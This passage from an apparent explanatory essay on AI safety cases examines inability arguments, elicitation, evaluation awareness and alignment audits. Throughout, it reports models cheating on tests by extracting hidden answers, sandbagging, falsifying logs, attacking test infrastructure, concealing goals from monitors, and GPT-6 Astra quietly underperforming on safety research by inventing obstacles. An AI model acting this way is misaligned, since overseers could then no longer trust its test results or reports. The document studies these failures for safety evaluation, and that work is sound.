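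## Can tests show that a model lacks a dangerous ability?

Inability arguments are appealing because a developer who could show that a model lacks a dangerous ability would not need to prove anything about hidden objectives or the monitoring around the model.

No number of failures can prove that a model lacks an ability, though a single success proves that it has one. The 3/n bound only limits how often the model would succeed under the testers' conditions. To conclude that the model cannot do the task, a developer needs several further claims, each of which depends on an assumption.

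### From a harm to a test score

The fullest public example is the inability argument for cyberattacks mentioned earlier, which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote as a proof of concept in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They observed that developers were already relying on similar arguments, often without writing them down. The argument's top claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. They didn't put a number on "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably.

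The argument begins with a harm scenario, made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with no security training, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The target is critical national infrastructure, such as the water supply. The developer claims that the model cannot make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. Nobody can examine every scenario, so the developer picks the easiest ones, reasoning that a model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. This assumes that the experts who choose the scenarios know which attacks are easiest, and that what is hard for people is also hard for the model.

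The next step is to identify the abilities that the scenario requires, which here are finding a weakness in the target's software and exploiting it. Under the template, a model's failure at either task is enough to rule the scenario out. This assumes that the attacker needs the model for both, but someone who bought details of a weakness from a criminal would need help only with exploiting it.

Testers cannot have a model attack a real water company, so they use stand-in tasks. Goemans and colleagues choose capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a practice system. A computer can mark these automatically. Using them assumes that a model that does badly at the exercises would also do badly against real infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting this assumption with expert opinion and experiments, and warn that evaluators under commercial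 pressure may choose tasks that the model happens to fail.

Testers also need a threshold for judging scores. To find out what counts as apprentice-level, they should give the same exercises to real non-experts and apprentices. This comparison assumes that paid volunteers behave like criminals, who may be more determined and work under different constraints.

The last step is to conclude from a score below the threshold that the model lacks the ability. This conclusion depends on the testers having brought out everything the model can do. Goemans and colleagues name two ways this can fail: the testers may not try hard enough, or the model may deliberately underperform. They assume there are no others, and acknowledge that they have no evidence for this assumption.

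They also acknowledge that the template treats each claim as simply true or false, and suggest giving each claim a probability. If a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of the five assumptions, and the assumptions are independent, the reviewer should be only 77 per cent confident that all five hold. At 90 per cent confidence in each, that falls to 59 per cent.

Experiments could raise some of these numbers. A developer can measure how apprentices perform, or check whether exercise scores predict success on a realistic copy of a power company's network. Testing whether the list of scenarios is complete is much harder, because developers can't test a scenario they haven't thought of. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

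### Attacks that nobody has thought of

All of this covers conventional attacks, which use known techniques. Nobody can write the scenarios for novel attacks in advance, so for those Goemans and colleagues instead ask for evidence that the developer monitors the model's use and the wider threat, will revise the safety case if a new danger appears, and can take the model offline quickly.

Feakins and colleagues criticise this claim, numbered C2.2, for its missing argument. This is a minor complaint about the diagram, since the accompanying text explains why monitoring is there, but the gap matters once someone tries to write the argument. It would be roughly that the developer will notice a novel attack and respond in time, so the harm will stay within acceptable limits. That is a reason to expect limited harm, but not a reason to think that the model cannot carry out or assist a novel attack.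 Part of the inability argument has become a control argument without being labelled as one.

Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for the control argument. An attack might do its damage before anyone responds, particularly if the model's weights are public and nobody can recall the copies. The developer also has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. They leave both problems to a complete safety case.

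The flaw is therefore serious for this branch of the argument, but it does not affect the tests for conventional attacks. No test of the model's ability could support C2.2 as an inability claim, because testers would have to design an exercise around an attack that nobody has imagined. The developer could repair the argument by claiming only that harm from novel attacks will be limited, and measuring how long detection and shutdown take in drills.

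The branch looked speculative in 2024, when no language model had yet led to a novel attack, but it has since become central. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the company's Critical cybersecurity rating, either of which is sufficient. One is that the model can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

### Absent, or not brought out?

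A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. How much effort elicitation requires depends on the attacker in the scenario. A modest effort may be enough for a novice with a chat window, but Goemans and colleagues want testers to use the best elicitation known when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service. Testers would try many prompts, connect the model to tools such as a web browser, and build software that lets it plan and act over many steps. They would also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples of the task done well. Goemans and colleagues say that such additions can improve performance dramatically, and that testers should stop only when no known technique is expected to produce another large gain.

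That stopping rule depends on what is known at the time, so techniques published after release remain a problem, as they did in the case for M. An intelligence service may also have private training examples that are better than the testers'. Goemans and colleagues address both problems by setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin.

Refusals are a simpler source of error. A model that refuses a task may be able to do it, but an automatic marker records a failure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) scored refusals as zero when testing models alone on a set of virology design problems. That is reasonable for measuring the help an ordinary user would get, but it would be a mistake when arguing that a model lacks an ability, because an attacker may get round the refusal. OpenAI avoided the problem in its 2026 exploit tests of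 GPT-6 Astra by publishing results for a restricted access tier intended for security work, rather than for the default version.

Zhang and colleagues also found that people can be poor at eliciting what a model can do. They gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, either with internet access alone or with several mid-2025 models as well. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. A study that measures only what novices achieve with a model can therefore underestimate what a more skilful attacker would achieve with it.

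The study had only 57 participants, and they knew which group they were in. On three of the four task sets with an expert comparison, the assisted novices beat experts who had only the internet. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, so this comparison probably overstates how well the novices did relative to the experts.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that models of the time were very unlikely to be able to do this. Their defence is again fine-tuning, because training on correct solutions should push a model towards its real level. They argue that a model could resist this only after a sudden jump in ability, which developers might notice by tracking how performance grows from one model to the next. But even without such a jump, fine-tuning may fail to reveal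 a hidden ability if the example solutions are poor or use a method that does not suit the model.

Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that deals only with human misuse. That is true only if a model that withholds an ability from testers also withholds it from criminals. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included a separate claim that the company's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from "diffuse sandbagging" by a misaligned model.

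### Eleven hours or 270?

Scores can also be too high. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, usually reports a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

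In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests it would have to pass. The estimate of Sol's ability depends almost entirely on whether and how one counts these runs.

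| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The interval in the middle row is so wide because discarding the runs left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

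Part of the problem is a measurement fault. The test environments had leaks, which METR could close before running the test again. METR also suspects that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often models cheat, and it could check this by varying them. Running Sol more often in the leaky environments would not help, because each row of the table measures something different and more runs would only make those measurements more precise.

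The choice between the rows also depends on which ability the safety case is about. If the claim is that Sol cannot carry out weeks of research unaided, a run in which it copied the answer should count as a failure, because an open research problem has no answer to copy. If the claim is that Sol cannot break into protected systems, extracting a hidden file is a small example of that ability, and counting the run as a failure would hide it. The figure of 270 hours would still be wrong for this second claim, because the length of a task doesn't show how hard the break-in was. A task that takes a programmer twenty hours may have a leak that takes ten minutes to find. A developer has to decide what counts as the ability before reading off the score, because collecting more data cannot settle that question.

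METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Together, these suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. The inference is reasonable, but METR's claim that Sol lacks this ability no longer depends on the test designed to support it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, and advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

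### Do stand-in tasks predict harm?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether good scores on computer-based biology tests translate into success in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes.

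The main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). Many of the same models had outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge.

The result is weaker evidence of no effect than it appears, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from a success rate of 6.6 per cent to about 12.4 per cent. Bayes' rule applies here as it does to a safety test. With the usual false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a trial that finds no significant effect multiplies the odds in favour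 of a doubling by 0.64/0.95, or 0.67. A reader who thought a doubling 50 per cent likely before the trial should still think it 40 per cent likely afterwards. The trial had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so a reader who thought that 50 per cent likely should now think it 22 per cent likely.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a substantial benefit, though the researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. Because the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people finished,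 it deserves less weight than the planned one.

Even so, the laboratory estimate of 1.42 is well below the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found in a computer-based study with similar models. The comparison is rough because the two numbers measure different things, but some of the trial's results may help explain the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching it. For the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, which a novice cannot easily recognise. Participants may also not have used the models to their full ability, since 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image. But heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells.

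This makes high scores on written tests look like poor evidence of danger. An inability argument relies on the opposite inference, from a low score to safety, which the trial did not test. Testing it would mean taking a model that does badly on the stand-in tasks and seeing whether it still helps people in the laboratory. It might, because much of the benefit that Hong and colleagues saw was in getting started, such as working out an approach and which materials to request. The written tests mostly ask expert-level questions, so a model could fail them and still help a novice get started.

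The trial also bears on the assumption that experts can pick out the easiest scenario. More than half of the group without models succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. The DNA assembly and virus production tasks were much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do. But the models date from mid-2025, and participants could use GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the tested models' main weaknesses. A better trial, with more people and more time, is feasible, but developers would have replaced the tested models before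 the results came out.

Developers still use stand-ins, some of them more elaborate. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a biology model, lists tests of laboratory protocols and virology troubleshooting. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two newer tests. In the first, a model predicts the outcomes of 21 real experiments whose results are not yet public, so it cannot have seen the answers in training. In the second, the model plans changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Both tests are closer to research than written questions are, but neither measures whether a novice would succeed at hands-on laboratory work.

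### Where developers no longer claim inability

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities in its then unreleased model Astra. The developer has to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so an inability argument fails once the developer cannot rule that ability out, even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous.

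Proof that Astra had the ability came within weeks. It scored 100 per cent on a benchmark in which models write exploits for known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built a complete attack on a well-protected browser. The attack ran commands on the computer once someone opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating, the first for any of its models, and released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company had significantly strengthened its protections in response.

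A second Critical rating came on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security specialists. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. Testers hardly need stand-in tasks for a model this capable, because they can run it on real software and count the flaws it finds.

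Anthropic uses two thresholds in biology and chemistry. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities too, and gave it the same protections. This is a precaution, and it doesn't require Anthropic to have shown that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help. Waiting for that kind of proof would take a long time, given how little the Hong trial could establish in eight weeks.

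The claim that models fall short of CB-2 is also weakening. In June, Anthropic called this judgement much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier wording covered helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the newer wording, the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that would help a moderately resourced team without being able to replace the specialists might meet the old threshold but not the new one, with identical test results.

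Once a developer concedes that a model has a dangerous ability, it has to argue for safety from the model's tendencies and the safeguards around it. OpenAI says Astra could cause severe harm if people misuse it or if it takes unauthorised actions on its own. To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers that look for abuse, and limited access to the most advanced functions. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker with twenty of them would have an 83 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The argument against misuse therefore depends heavily on the classifiers and access limits.

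The evidence about unauthorised actions shows what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible security tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but Astra may well have been able to attack the infrastructure and chosen not to in those tests. A sound inability result holds whatever the model is trying to do, whereas a result about tendency holds only if the model makes the same choice in real use, where the opportunities and instructions will differ. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions so that it can stop a task that looks unauthorised.

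These arguments still rely partly on models lacking certain abilities, but the abilities are now narrower. The main argument in Anthropic's August risk report begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then turns to the models' tendencies and the company's precautions. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. They are particularly hard to test for, because a model that is good at acting covertly could use that skill to mislead its testers.

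## What if the model knows it is being tested?

Engineers assume that the thing they are testing does not adjust to the test, and they rarely need to write this down. A model that misled its testers would break that assumption. Before opening a bridge, engineers may park loaded lorries on it and measure how far the deck bends. The deck would bend just as far under any other lorries of the same weight. If it bends further a year later, something physical has changed, such as the temperature or the state of the steel, and engineers can test for that too.

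An engine runs the same way on a test rig as on the road unless someone designs it not to. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A frontier model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because it processes everything in its context, including any detail that reveals a test, and its training has rewarded it for working out what a task requires.

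Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will see a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the true figure. Testers who know the recognition rate can correct for it, and more trials will make the corrected figure more precise. If the model recognises every test, testers will see no failures whatever the true rate is, and more trials will not help. How much test recognition weakens a safety case therefore depends on how often models recognise tests and what they do when they recognise one.

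### How often models recognise a test

In a 2025 study described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked nine models which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. Two human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. Models and humans both did worse on ordinary chat, where the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 and the humans scored 0.81.

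All the models guessed "test" too often. The question itself may have encouraged this, since some of them took it as a sign of a test. The study therefore shows what models can work out when asked, but not how often they raise the subject themselves.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a measurement of how often a model recognised that it was being tested at two points in its training. They used an experimental OpenAI model from the training of o3, before any safety training. The model was going through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score on a set of tasks, and these tasks were meant to make it more capable. The researchers gave the same alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, to one copy of the model from early in this stage and one from late in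 it. The share of cases in which the model's written reasoning identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn said that some of the alignment training they tried at least doubled evaluation awareness.

The model had not trained on any alignment scenarios at this stage, so having seen similar tests in training does not explain the increase. It had not started to call everything an alignment test either. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the figure stayed at zero throughout on tests of ability. The researchers also ran two versions of a scenario in which the model learns that it is being evaluated. In one, a score above a threshold would stop its release, and in the other a score below the threshold would. Talk of the evaluation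 increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to score badly. This means training had strengthened something that depended on what the model stood to gain or lose.

OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a scenario is graded or monitored from outside the scenario. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might notice if it didn't is metagaming, whether it is in a test or in real use. Metagaming did increase on tests of ability as well. Yet the model's behaviour did not improve along with it, and in many of the alignment scenarios the model misbehaved at least as often at the end of the stage as at the beginning.

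In January 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo two early versions of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports that Apollo gave the model's awareness of being tested as a reason it could not properly evaluate the model's alignment.

All these counts depend on the model writing down its suspicion. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released to a few customers in April 2026, suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts without writing it down. Someone who read only the reasoning would have counted the model as unaware in those transcripts. Researchers have to estimate unwritten suspicion by interpreting the model's internal activity, so the figure is less certain than a count of written statements and could be too high or too low.

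In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model has to record values that exceed a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Between the late copy described above and the released version of o3, metagaming in this scenario fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of runs, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Alignment training may have taught the model to be honest for the intended reason, or it may have taught the model to stop writing down its reasoning about graders. OpenAI could not yet tell which, and a safety case could confidently cite the 0.7 per cent misbehaviour rate only if the first explanation is correct.

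Anthropic made a similar admission in its August 2026 risk report. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe, and says its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

### Does recognition make models behave better?

Most people would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test, and a small experiment on an Anthropic model in November 2026 fits that expectation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a scenario that offers the model an easy chance to misbehave. Adding a line saying that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34 per cent to 7. The same line reduced the share for its predecessor,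 Fable 5.1, only from 57 per cent to 53.

peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single honeypot. But a second observation points the same way. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated at all in most of the honeypots in peralice's benchmark, and it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. Anyone who had seen only the honeypots would have thought the model much more honest than it was.

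Other models behave worse when they think someone is grading them. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, which they named Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them broken or impossible in ways that rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated freely on graded tasks but refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. A test that this model recognized as a test would therefore make it look more dangerous than it is with ordinary users.

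The best evidence on models that people use comes from Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. OpenAI's remark that its tests could rank models without predicting their failure rates was based on this study. Hsu and Arnesen took an OpenAI test of whether agents respect warnings they come across during long tasks. For six models, they compared the test results with similar decisions in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

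All six models did worse in the test than in real use, whereas they should have done better if recognising a test improved their behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models had certainly noticed something, because their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of attempts in real use.

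Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that the models often misjudged the test's purpose. Some guessed that it measured resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the material an agent reads. An agent that suspects such an attack has a good reason to ignore a warning it finds in a file, but in this test ignoring the warning counted as a failure. The models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts in which they guessed the true purpose, 22.8 per cent of those in which they made the opposite guess, and 46.1 per cent of all attempts.

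Those figures alone could mislead, because wrong guesses might be more common in the harder cases. The researchers therefore also varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. So the simple expectation is wrong about the direction of the gap in these six models. It is also wrong about the cause, since knowing about the test had no significant effect without a belief about what the test rewarded.

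On these results the models are safer at work than in the test, but the matches between test cases and real cases were only approximate, and only six models were tested. The intervention is also a reason for concern, because a model's score went up when it knew the purpose of the test, though nothing else about the model had changed. If the next model is better at guessing the purpose, its score will rise even if it respects warnings no more often at work. A model with a reason to look safe would benefit from guessing correctly, and it would behave more safely in the test than at work.

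In a safety case, nobody can treat a test score as a best or worst case without comparing it with something else, because the bias could go either way and its direction can change from one model to the next. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the gap directly, as people who hold the measurement position would recommend.

### Could the Mythos Preview assessment have found a hidden goal?

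A model may innocently adjust its behavior because it is confused about the purpose of a test. A more serious worry is that it is hiding a goal its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) argues that Mythos Preview is not such a model. When it was published, Anthropic's staff were already using the model heavily to write code and do research, often with little supervision. The worry was that the model might use this access to tamper with safety research, plant weaknesses in software, or influence the training of later models.

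Anthropic distinguishes two possible forms of misalignment. In the context-dependent form, a model is sound in most situations and misbehaves only in certain, perhaps very rare, ones. In the coherent form, the model acts much like a single agent with a bad goal that affects most of what it does, even when its behaviour looks harmless. Anthropic considers the coherent form more dangerous because such a model could wait for its best opportunity or combine many small actions. It also expects this form to be easier to find, since the model could reveal its misalignment in almost any situation.

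The assessment found one worrying pattern: when Mythos Preview met an obstacle, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish its task, and in rare cases earlier versions seemed to cover this up. The assessment found no sign of a coherent bad goal. Anthropic acknowledges three possible explanations: the model has no such goal, the model hid it, or the assessment never created the conditions in which it would show.

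Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview is too bad at keeping secrets to have concealed a goal across every part of the assessment. In one test it cites, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a secret side task while a monitor watches it work on something else. Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length in writing, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. In another test, an investigator tried to extract a password that the model had instructions never to reveal, and no recent Claude model could reliably keep it secret over a long conversation.

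This is an inability argument and has the usual weaknesses of one. A model with a hidden goal would have a motive to do badly on tests of secret-keeping, because a poor result would make its developer trust the other tests. Anthropic admits that it cannot rule out such deliberate underperformance. It tried many prompts and a version of the model trained to refuse less, but it did not fine-tune the model on the secret-keeping tasks, because it thought that training directly against a monitor would make the model unrealistically good at them. The tests also put the secret in the model's instructions, where it may be harder to keep than a goal acquired in training.

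Anthropic trusts the scores mainly because they rose by plausible amounts from one model to the next. To fake this, a model would have had to work out its predecessors' scores and aim slightly above them, probably without writing down any of its reasoning. That is a fair argument for SHADE-Arena. It is weaker for the password test and for a test of whether a model can act at a very low, steady rate, because Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6 on both, a result Anthropic calls surprising.

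In July 2026 Alexa Pan published an analysis of the report, in which she asked how likely the assessment was to find a coherent misaligned goal if there had been one. This probability is the detection rate from the earlier discussion of Bayes' rule, and it is hardest to estimate for this claim. Pan still broadly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because she thought such a goal was improbable before anyone had run a test.

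A reader can doubt the assessment and still consistently accept its conclusion. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the model has a hidden goal, and assume the assessment raises no false alarms. A clean result lowers that probability to 0.4 per cent if the assessment would have caught the goal 80 per cent of the time, and to 1.6 per cent if it would have caught it only 20 per cent of the time. Both results are low mainly because the reader's initial estimate was low. A reader who starts at 30 per cent ends at 8 per cent with the better assessment and 26 per cent with the worse one, and would probably want to know which assessment Anthropic had run.

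So the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Anthropic bases its own low prior partly on experience. Companies and the public had used its earlier models on an enormous scale, and Anthropic would expect to have seen signs if one of them had been pursuing a bad goal. The company has also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment.

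Both reasons weaken as models improve. The absence of warning signs counts as evidence only if earlier models lacked the skill to hide a goal while in use, which Anthropic believes was true of models up to Opus 4.6. The gap in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave this record less weight than before. It also ran its deliberate attempts on Claude Sonnet 4, a much less capable model. In addition, a technical fault had exposed the model's written reasoning to the scoring programs in 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. Training may therefore have rewarded reasoning that looked good, and Anthropic does not know whether this had a significant effect. As these reasons weaken, a developer who relies on a low prior will have to replace it with better detection.

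### Planted faults and natural ones

Measuring a detection rate requires models that testers know for certain are faulty. A laboratory developing a blood test can try it on patients whose illness other methods have confirmed, but nobody has a collection of frontier models with confirmed hidden goals that arose on their own. Researchers therefore build model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known fault, and check whether an audit finds the fault. The table lists the exercises that Anthropic describes.

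| Faulty models | Who looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 model, fine-tuned to be subtly misaligned and to make this hard to discover | Human investigators | Found the fault and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with instructions to behave in ten odd ways | Automated auditor alone | Found 7 of 10 |
| Four Claude Sonnet 4 models, subtly misaligned through realistic training | Automated auditor, then a brief human review | Rated all four worse than normal versions |
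| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 models, trained to undermine Anthropic but not to hide it | One person with an automated auditor | Found all three and cleared two sound models |
| A model trained to add flaws to code only under a particular condition | The alignment audit used in practice | Missed it |

The successes are evidence that audits can work. The Haiku result is particularly useful because the researchers had worked hard to conceal the fault. The Sonnet 4.5 exercise included sound models, which made it possible to tell a good auditor from one that flags every model. In the Sonnet 4 exercise, the reviewers also found worrying behaviour in the normal versions, though less of it, so their test separated the two groups less sharply than "four out of four" suggests.

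The samples are too small to give a detection rate. Finding three faults out of three is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as low as 37 per cent. Finding seven out of ten is compatible with anything from about 35 to 93 per cent. One of the three faults the automated auditor missed was quiet underperformance in research, which looked like ordinary lack of ability. Anthropic considers this fault relevant to the dangers the report covers.

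Only the most recent exercise failed. The model's fault appeared only under a condition that neither the audit nor the staff's current use of the model produced, though Anthropic thinks the condition could plausibly occur in real use. The company's separate monitoring system caught the harmful behaviour when it occurred, and its tools for checking training data flagged the data that had produced the fault. Anthropic adds that the same fault in Mythos Preview would do no harm until staff changed how they used the model. That is a reasonable point about the present risk, but companies often change their tools, and the audit would have given no warning.

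Larger collections of model organisms would make the percentages more precise. AuditBench, a benchmark that Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026, has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not confess to when asked. An automated investigator could uncover many of them, though some tools that worked well on their own gave it little help. Its success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Behaviours taught through documents describing them were easier to find than those taught through examples, and training the models harder against confessing made them harder to audit. A detection rate measured on planted faults therefore depends partly on how they were planted, and faults that arise by themselves in training get there in some other way.

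OpenAI found one such fault in GPT-6 Astra in late 2026. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, as quoted by thezvi, reports that during safety and alignment work the model kept adding needless steps, abandoning working solutions, and claiming obstacles that did not exist or that it had created. In most sessions its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The researchers then built a test from matched pairs of programming tasks. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden requirements when the task was described as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was described as capabilities work.

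Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and that the model may treat such tasks as dubious without openly refusing them. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation. Still, few researchers would have thought to plant a fault like this one, which had no clear goal and left hardly any trace in the model's reasoning. People found it by working with the model, and measured it only once they knew what to look for.

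Natural faults like Astra's could eventually become the known positives that auditors need. They would be a biased sample, though, because they include only the faults that somebody noticed, and an audit that caught all of them might still miss most of the others. The bias in model organisms is harder to judge. The measured detection rate will be too low if the planted faults are stealthier than those that training produces by accident, and too high if they are cruder. Nobody can tell which is true without some natural faults for comparison.

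### Does every test for concealment need another?

Critics who hold the conceptual position can argue that these difficulties lead to a regress. Suppose a developer worries that a model recognises its safety tests and adjusts its behaviour, and builds another test to check. A model that can recognise the original tests may recognise this one too, and behave during it like a model that never adjusts. Checking for that requires yet another test, which is open to the same doubt. If each test can be trusted only when a further test confirms it, none of them supports the claim that the model behaves in use as it did in testing.

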